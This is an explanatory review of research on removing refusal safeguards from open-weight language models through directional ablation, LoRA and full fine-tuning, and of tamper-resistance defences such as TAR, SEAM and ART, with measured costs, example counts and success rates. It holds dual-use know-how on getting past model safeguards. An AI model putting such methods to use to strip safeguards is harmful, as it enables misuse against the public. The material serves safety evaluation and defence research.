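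Most of the other differences are uncertain. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random starting point, the share of prompts refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. Only the OLMo increase was large enough to distinguish from this variation under both of Young's methods of estimating it. The Gemma increase came entirely from 200 prompts about malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma refused less than the older one after direction-based removal. The paired models also differ in size and architecture, so even the OLMo result can't be attributed to safety training alone.

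A high figure in this test also doesn't mean that a model is safe from editing. Young tested edited copies that other people had already published. One copy of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's most effective edit. A copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0%. Both copies stayed within a point of the original model on average capability. Someone willing to make a larger change had therefore already removed nearly all refusals from Olmo 3.1, apparently the most resistant of the newer models. Both models are ordinary releases, unlike the experimental models that researchers have trained to keep refusing after such an edit.

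### Why keyword counts mislead

The figures above depend on a judge that reads the whole answer. People who make edited models often use keyword matching instead, which takes fewer resources. Keyword matching tends to overstate the success of jailbreaks, but with edited models it sometimes overstates success and sometimes understates it.

Arditi and colleagues give examples of both ways a keyword count can misclassify an answer. An edited Gemma model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a harmless mixture of household ingredients. A keyword count would record this as a success because the answer contained no refusal phrase. An edited Qwen model began by saying that it could not help with an illegal request but then gave a harmful outline, which a keyword count would record as a refusal.

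These errors can cancel out in an average but still distort results for individual models. Across the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison, keyword counts over the first 100 tokens gave an overall refusal rate within half a percentage point of the judge's. For individual models, they were off by 7 points on average, some too high and some too low. Keyword counts over the full answer put the refusal rate 8.4 points above the judge's, mostly because the edited models still added warnings and disclaimers late in answers that otherwise complied. For eight edited models published by others, the refusal rate was 22.9% by keyword count and 6.4% according to the judge.

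Young had no human ratings to check which measure was right. A second judging model agreed closely with the first, but two similar judges can share the same errors. The keyword count and the judge agreed much less on edited models than on the originals, which is a problem for anyone who picks an edit because its keyword count is low.

Even an accurate refusal count is a poor measure of harm. For the four larger pairs, Young ran a separate classifier on the edited models' answers that were not refusals, and it rated 75.1% of them as harmful. The rest presumably included evasions, harmless replies and failed attempts.

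### What the edit costs

The original edit did little damage to general ability. For the largest model in each family that Arditi and colleagues studied, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Scores fell further for some smaller models, including Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points in mathematics.

Scores on one test, TruthfulQA, fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The test asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, including conspiracy theories. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B challenged the premise. The edited version said there was no definitive proof, but then offered reasons why governments might hide the truth. Correcting a false premise seems to be similar enough to refusing that the edit weakens both. The size of the loss depends partly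 on how the direction is chosen. Erasing the direction found from averages lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while Wollschläger and colleagues lowered it only to 56.7 with a direction optimised to leave harmless answers unchanged.

Recent models show a similar range. Across Young's 42 edited models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. In 41 of them, the edit also reduced mistaken refusals of harmless requests. But the usual check, which measures how much the first token of harmless answers changes, can miss serious damage. One further edit, adapted to Gemma 4's architecture, passed that check but lowered the model's score on a coding test by 53 points.

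An edit can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the original and edited versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model on a task that neither original ever refused. Each version received the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each version made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 predictions across the four versions.

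The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Neither model had any real skill at the task before or after editing, so the added optimism reflected a change in disposition rather than better judgment.

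Fafuła's paper is a single-author draft that covers one task. Both edited models came from the same publisher, so the shifts may partly reflect that publisher's procedure. The shifts would have been easy to miss because every answer from the edited models was in the required format, and the edited Qwen model did as well as the original on all of Fafuła's instruction-following checks.

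## Fine-tuning the safeguards away

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen, usually small set of examples. People can use it to remove refusals on purpose, without first finding where the model represents refusal, as directional ablation requires. People who fine-tune models for harmless jobs also often weaken refusals by accident.

### What a training step does

A fine-tuning example consists of a prompt $x_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Training changes the weights, written together as $\theta$, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

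$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every target answer a probability of 1, and it grows as the targets become less likely. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose. It then moves every weight slightly the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Most training software uses a refinement of this rule.

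Training pushes a target token's score up most strongly where the model gives that token a low probability. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, the loss changes with that token's score at a rate of $p_j - 1$ for the target token and $p_j$ for any other. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives 98% to the first word of a refusal and 0.1% to the first word of a compliant target answer. The training step pushes the compliant word's score up with a strength of 0.999 and the refusal word's score down with a strength of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. Further into the answer, the model may already give the next target word 90%, and the upward push there is only 0.1. Training on harmful answers therefore acts mostly on the few tokens where the model would otherwise refuse. The same weights process every request, so the change usually spreads to requests outside the training set.

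### What LoRA changes about the cost

Training every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer has to store a gradient and usually two running averages for each one. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Where a layer would multiply its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, the model instead computes

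$$h = Wx + BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

The fixed weights can also be quantised, meaning stored with fewer bits each. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) puts the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 80 gigabytes with 8 bits per weight, and at least 35 gigabytes with 4 bits. The trained additions are saved as a small file called an adapter, which other people can attach to their own copies of the model without repeating the training.

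### Removing refusal on purpose

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its programming interface. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5 before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates differ because the researchers used different system prompts.

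| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting (highest of three training lengths) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless instruction set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama 2, it took five updates to the weights.

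The identity-shifting examples contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. They trained the model to adopt an obedient persona and to begin its answers with a fixed, agreeable phrase. The researchers also used the persona's instructions when they tested the models, so this result combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. But the same instructions had failed on the original models and worked only after fine-tuning.

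Lermen and colleagues did the same to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used LoRA on one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. On their own set of 783 harmful questions, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 0.6%. A person read all the answers to catch refusals that keyword matching had missed. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 62% to 63%. The fine-tuned model also answered most of 103 questions about copyright, a subject the training examples didn't cover.

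According to *Badllama 3* (2024), the processor time needed to remove refusals has since fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard methods removed refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and the resulting adapter took up less than 100 megabytes.

Much larger models cost more to modify, but the sums are still small. In a safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by researchers from several institutions, one tester cut refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving the model's core capabilities, using about ten hours of work and under $500 of computing. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to respond to a particular jailbreak, removed DeepSeek-R1's safeguards without reducing the quality of its answers.

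### Why so little training is enough

Qi and colleagues contrast their 100 or fewer harmful examples with the thousands or millions that developers use for safety training. Removing refusal takes fewer examples partly because it is an easier task. It only requires pushing the model towards answering, whereas developers have to teach the model to refuse many kinds of harmful request while still answering harmless ones that look similar.

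Removing refusal also doesn't require teaching the model the subject of the request, because the model learned subjects such as chemistry and programming in pre-training. Ten examples can't teach them. The identity-shifting result is the clearest evidence, because the examples contained no harmful material and the harmful answers must have drawn on what the model already knew.

The necessary change in behaviour is also small. If safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as the shallow account holds, fine-tuning only has to change those tokens. Fine-tuning on one topic can also weaken safeguards on others. Microsoft (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on a single, fairly mild prompt about fake news, and the model became more permissive in every category of a broad safety test. The study covered fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, according to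 TechInformed. The broad effect is consistent with the finding from activations that different kinds of refusal share a common core.

Another reason is that nothing in the new loss rewards refusing. The loss is calculated only from the training examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, it doesn't penalize a step that destroys refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding examples of refusals to the training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 100 safety examples alongside the 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful responses was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. But adding 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset only cut the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%. The lack of refusal examples can't be the whole explanation, because the loss doesn't directly reward most of a model's other abilities either, and many of them survive fine-tuning better than refusal does.

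Refusal might be more fragile because fewer weights support it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in two Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then deleted those that mattered only for refusing. With less than 3% of its weights deleted, the smaller model went from refusing every harmful request to refusing fewer than 10%. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. They also split each weight matrix into simpler components and found that about 2.5% of these were critical to safety.

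Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the weights most important to safety are frozen. Wei and colleagues froze those weights in the smaller model and fine-tuned it on harmless Alpaca examples. With 10 examples, freezing about two-thirds of the model's weights reduced the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the share fell only from 94% to 89%. The researchers identified refusals by keyword matching, which probably makes all these figures too high. Fine-tuning can evidently bypass the original safety mechanism by changing other weights. The small number of critical weights explains why deleting them works so well, but it is at best part of the reason fine-tuning works.

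Safety may not be so separable from a model's other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that the directions in weight space that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. Wei and colleagues also saw some of this overlap. When they deleted the weights most important to safety, including those that ordinary tasks also needed, accuracy on the ordinary tests fell to about 35%.

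### Losing refusal by accident

Malicious fine-tuning aims to remove safeguards, but a developer can also weaken a model's refusals without realising it while trying to improve the model at a legitimate task. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot fine-tuned for high-school students, whose developer trusts the original model's safety training and doesn't retest the chatbot's safety.

In the experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but it weakened them every time. Both models became especially prone to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a developer who checks only a few obvious requests about violence could miss the damage.

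More recent models can stop refusing most harmful requests after very little harmless training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 100 Alpaca examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and a Qwen2.5 model's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. These increases are much larger than Qi and colleagues found with whole datasets, probably because Guo and colleagues trained more aggressively. Llama's MMLU score also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged more than its refusals. The Qwen model lost only 4.6 points on MMLU, so its result is better evidence that refusal is especially fragile.

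Fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens safety partly because some of them push the weights against it, which is a common explanation, but avoiding those examples doesn't prevent the loss. Earlier work reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that harmless examples weaken a model's safety when they resemble harmful ones in its internal representations. Guo and colleagues tested how much of the loss this explains by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The rate of harmful answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100.

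This is puzzling because a model has billions of weights, and there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning on a harmless task should disturb the few directions that safety depends on. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random step of length 1 has an expected squared overlap of $d/n$ with any fixed set of $d$ perpendicular directions. If $d$ is 100 and $n$ is 8 billion, that is about one part in 80 million.

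Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this calculation only describes the first step. The gradient changes as the weights move, so training follows a curved path, and a path that starts parallel to a cliff edge can still curve over it. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along the safety-sensitive directions after training time $t$ grows at least as fast as $\gamma t^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the task bends the path towards them. The damage grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by the sharpness $\lambda$ of the safety loss in those directions:

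$$\text{damage} \gtrsim \lambda(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

Doubling the training time would then multiply the minimum damage by 16. This could explain why refusals seem to fail suddenly.

The result applies only early in training, and only where the task bends the path in this way. Springer and colleagues conclude that better data can't fix the problem. That conclusion is too strong if better data includes examples of refusals, which add a term to the loss that counteracts the damage. Adding such examples reduced the damage in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

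Fine-tuning may also weaken safeguards by pulling a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour, because the model was trained on far more data in pre-training than in safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this effect, known as elasticity, among the proposed causes.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal signal for refusal intact but stops it from determining the output. In the fine-tuned model, the leaning towards refusal still rose from layer to layer, but the leaning towards compliance rose earlier and higher. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's activation largely determines the next token in any model.

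Refusal is also quick to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. This helps a developer who weakened a model's refusals by accident and tests for it, but it doesn't protect against someone who removes them deliberately.

LoRA sometimes reduces the accidental loss of safeguards. After Guo and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples, the model gave harmful answers to 2.4% of requests, but after 5,000 examples the figure was 44.8%. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), however, found that models that process both images and text lost more safety with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The training data in that study contained some harmful examples, and the two methods performed similarly once the researchers removed them.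 The models apparently learned the harmful examples more readily with LoRA, so it is not a reliable safeguard for a developer who hasn't checked the data.

### TamperBench

These studies used different models, training data and ways of scoring answers, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against the same nine attacks. Eight were base models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, eight were the post-trained versions of those models, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

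Two of the attacks simulated accidents by fine-tuning on harmless text, one with LoRA and the other on all the weights. Six fine-tuned on harmful examples. The ninth altered the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, without changing the weights.

An attack can look weak because the attacker chose poor training settings. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials. They considered only trials that lowered the model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than 10%, so a model that began at 45% could fall no lower than 40.5%. They then kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. The limit on lost MMLU points matters because careless fine-tuning can wreck a model. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3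 8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on the MMLU test. They did not run a search for the ninth attack because each run was too expensive, so its results may understate what it can do.

All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74. The table gives the average score across all models for the six attacks that used harmful examples.

| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
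| With a jailbreak that sets helpfulness against safety | 0.84 |
| Plain, all weights | 0.82 |
| Plain, LoRA | 0.81 |
| With a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| In French | 0.76 |
| With a jailbreak that changes the style of the request | 0.76 |

The first attack was the most effective of the nine on 14 of the 21 models, but the margins were small, and plain fine-tuning did nearly as well. The harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, to an average of 0.35 for the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct. The attack on the prompt's internal representation had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

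A high final score doesn't always mean that a model lost strong safeguards. Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores in the test, but it had already scored 0.64 before tampering. The base models had no refusal training in the usual sense. In a small sample of answers that the researchers read, the untouched Llama base models mostly continued the user's question instead of answering it, and fine-tuning made them answer more directly. For these models, part of the increase came from learning to act like an assistant.

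Post-training had opposite effects in two of the model families. The post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up less harmful than their base versions. At 4 billion parameters, harmfulness averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model. After tampering, the post-trained model refused more often (15% of the time versus 9%), and its harmful answers were slightly less specific and convincing.

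After tampering, the post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than the base models, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. The two 8-billion-parameter versions refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave marginally better answers. Post-training had made Llama better at following instructions, and tampering removed its refusals but not that skill. Answer quality also explains why the smallest models scored lower on harmfulness. The smallest Qwen3 base model refused about as often as the largest after tampering, but wrote worse answers.

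### Hardened and larger models

None of the hardened models withstood the full set of attacks. The best result among the five ready-made ones came from TAR, a method that simulates tampering during training. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, and after malicious tampering the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, while the ordinary model refused 10%. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on the knowledge test, against about 45% for the ordinary model. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and marking these more leniently raised the score to 24%. Another method, CRL, kept the model's knowledge and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but on average it made no difference against malicious attacks.

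Hossain and colleagues then applied seven hardening methods to three models with 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods left the average score for malicious attacks within 0.04 of the unprotected model's on both post-trained models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, yet the average after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. CTRL's own technique may not have caused its drop in knowledge scores, since ordinary training on the same data lowered them just as much. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

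This comparison favoured the attacker, because the researchers tuned the attacks to each model but ran the defences with their original settings. To check whether this mattered, they tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning let one of them, Booster, cut Qwen3 8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, scores were still 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences. Tuned defences may therefore help against accidents and weak attacks, but these two did little against a determined attacker.

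A smaller test covered two larger models, with 30 trials per attack. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. With the strongest jailbreak-tuning attack, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and the smaller version 0.89. The larger models were no safer, but the small differences don't show that they were more vulnerable, because the main test used different training examples and more trials.

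The largest model in TamperBench had 70 billion parameters, and the leading open-weight models are now far larger. A high StrongREJECT score also doesn't show that a model has dangerous expertise. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. All the defences in the study were meant to preserve refusal, and the researchers did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

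## How removing safeguards differs from fine-tuning them away

Directional ablation and fine-tuning can both produce a model that answers harmful requests, but they change the weights in different ways, and a defence against one may fail against the other. Discussions of open-weight models often group such modifications together. For example, one sentence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists optimising a model for harmful uses, removing protective code and undoing safety training. Optimising a model for harmful uses can give it new abilities, while the other two only let people use abilities it already has.

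### Four acts

Filter removal means running a model without the external safeguards that came with it. Refusal editing means suppressing refusal with a targeted change to the weights or activations, as in directional ablation. Compliance training means fine-tuning a model on examples in which it does what the user asks. Capability training means fine-tuning a model to do something it previously could not do or did badly.

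| Act | What changes | Data needed | Effect on knowledge and general ability | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removal | The software around the model | None | None | Keeping the weights on a server that the developer or a host controls |
| Refusal editing | Some weights, or the activations | A few hundred harmful and harmless requests, without answers | Usually small, but some edits do serious damage | Training against simulated edits, or leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model |
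| Compliance training | All the weights, or small added matrices | As few as 10 to 100 requests with compliant answers | Most knowledge survives, but answers may get worse | Training against simulated fine-tuning, or leaving dangerous knowledge out |
| Capability training | All the weights, or small added matrices | Many specialised tasks and a way to score the answers | Ability in the chosen field may rise | Mainly the cost of data, expertise and computing, which gaps in the model's knowledge can raise |

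No defence in the last column is reliable once the weights are public, and an attacker can combine the acts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a worst-case risk assessment therefore has to cover malicious fine-tuning.

### Does safety training hide a capability or remove it?

Many researchers argue that safety training hides dangerous capabilities without removing them. In their view, the base model has the knowledge, post-training changes when the model uses it, and removing the safeguards restores its use. If they are right, a model's refusals are very weak evidence of what someone could do with its weights.

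Ordinary models seem to have relevant knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 chat models on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to dangerous skills. Accuracy rose from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model, compared with 25% for guessing. Because these were chat models, the results don't show that all of the knowledge came from pre-training. But the argument still works if a model picked up some of the knowledge in post-training, as long as the released weights contain it.

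To test the premise about post-training, the researchers needed to measure a model's knowledge even when it would refuse to answer. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters and counted the most probable letter as its answer. Accuracy was about the same before and after they removed the safeguards, so the refusal training had evidently left this knowledge in place. Research reviewed by Young similarly found that one common form of post-training left a model's ability to produce toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it.

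Whether removal restores the use of a capability is harder to test, because few people can judge whether an answer about weapons is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by teaching Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions with known answers, in school mathematics and biology. They then got past the refusals in eight ways and counted correct answers. Their measure of the damage is

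$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

where the accuracy after the jailbreak covers only questions that the model answered. The 70-billion-parameter model originally got 93.9% of the school mathematics questions right. A jailbreak in which a second model repeatedly rewrote the question had a tax of 91%, which would leave about 8% right. Fine-tuning the refusals away preserved most of the model's accuracy.

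The fine-tuning result supports the premise, with two reservations. The researchers fine-tuned on correct answers to legitimate questions, which could have taught the model some of the subject as well as making it willing to answer again. They had also trained the model to refuse in the first place, using fewer than 10,000 examples, and a developer's safety training may change a model more deeply. They did test a developer's safety training in the closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku, by rewording mathematics problems to sound criminal. Some jailbreaks got answers to over 99% of these problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

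A common and correct objection is that a model willing to comply with a harmful request may not be able to carry it out well. In one experiment that Young cites, removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusal still gives people access to whatever ability a model has, though a weak model has little harmful ability to expose.

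### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, built their toolkit to measure how much capability a model's safeguards hide. They define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would be a hazard in itself. They therefore estimate effective dangerous capability as a product:

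$$E = a \times c$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions and $c$ is the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. For biology, the StrongREJECT judge measured compliance on 283 requests written by another language model.

Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also used directional ablation on all but the largest model. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Without safeguards, compliance was as high as 95%.

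If a large model has an accuracy of 0.85 and fine-tuning raises its compliance from 0.04 to 0.95, its effective dangerous capability would rise from $0.85 \times 0.04 = 0.034$ to $0.85 \times 0.95 = 0.81$, an increase of about 0.77. A small model with an accuracy of 0.55 and the same compliance rates would go from 0.022 to 0.52, an increase of 0.50. The two models would look almost equally safe before fine-tuning. The measured results followed this pattern. The original models' scores were roughly constant across sizes, apart from the more compliant Llama 3.3 70B, while the scores without safeguards rose with size. Qwen2.5 models showed the same trend.

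The product is a rough measure, because a model that complied with everything and guessed every answer would still score 0.25. Correcting for guessing lowers accuracies of 55% and 85% to 40% and 80%, so the raw figures may understate how much more the large models know.

Other problems make the product too high. The WMDP questions are mostly harmless, and a model may be worse at answering a dangerous question in full than at choosing among four answers. Fine-tuning also typically lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. The loss was smaller in larger models, and directional ablation caused almost none. An ablated model and a fine-tuned one with the same product could therefore differ in how useful they are to an attacker.

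### Training gpt-oss to be more dangerous

The safety gap covers only what a model can already do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how much capability an attacker could add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who lacks the means to build such a model from scratch.

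Researchers trained one version of the model only to comply, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. This brought its refusals close to 0% without reducing its general capability. For biology, they combined this training with specialised data and practice at using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained a version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

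The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The trained version remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one internal biology test and did worse than o3 on the others. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below its "High" risk threshold.

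Cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so compliance training had no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to compliance training and browsing, so even this attempt to add capability worked largely by removing refusals and giving the model a browsing tool.

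OpenAI published results for the version with compliance training alone, partly because METR (2025), an outside AI evaluation organisation, had urged it to report which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" capability in either field. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds to METR.

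The attempt also wasn't a full test of the worst case. The training sets were small, the cybersecurity data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers didn't try to restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. One disappointing result also doesn't mean that capability training is generally weak. Moonshot's further post-training of Kimi K3 more than doubled the model's score on exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot is a leading developer with far more resources than most attackers.

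### Resisting fine-tuning but not ablation

Some defences aim to make refusal survive fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines whether models with such defences also resist attackers who don't fine-tune, and concentrates on two of them, TAR and SEAM. TAR, which TamperBench also covered, trains a model to keep refusing after simulated tampering. SEAM adjusts the weights so that training steps that improve harmful answers make ordinary answers worse.

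The researchers attacked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by applying directional ablation, by starting its answer with a generic agreeable opening, and by doing both. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in each of three test sets for which each attack succeeded.

| Test set and defence | No attack | Supplied opening | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, none | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
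| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench, none | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench, none | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against ablation on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but its figures are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting ones. Outside the table, the paper reports that ablation succeeds against TAR 68% of the time on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. The 77% is more plausible than the table's 33%, because the researchers report 68% for a search only about a fifth as large.

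These rates also overstate the attack's effectiveness, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 edits, covering every layer at three strengths, and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. A single edit chosen using separate requests succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails, 84% of AdvBench and only 8% of HarmBench. Ten chosen edits raised the rates to 70%, 96% and 93%, so an attacker doesn't need to try all 96 on each request. Against TAR on BeaverTails, one chosen edit succeeded on 6% of requests and ten succeeded on 15%.

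TAR's advantage may come partly from damage to the model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the undefended model scored 68.0%, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model 47.4%. A single ablation changed these scores by no more than 1.5 points. Ablation therefore released answers while leaving the models' general knowledge almost unchanged, as expected from the hidden-capability argument. TAR's resistance also varied between model families. In models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, ablation overcame TAR on 16% of BeaverTails requests for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma.

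Kuo and colleagues then built ART, which defends against ablation by simulating it during training. They compared it with the fine-tuning defences on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using BeaverTails and a different judge. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
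| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

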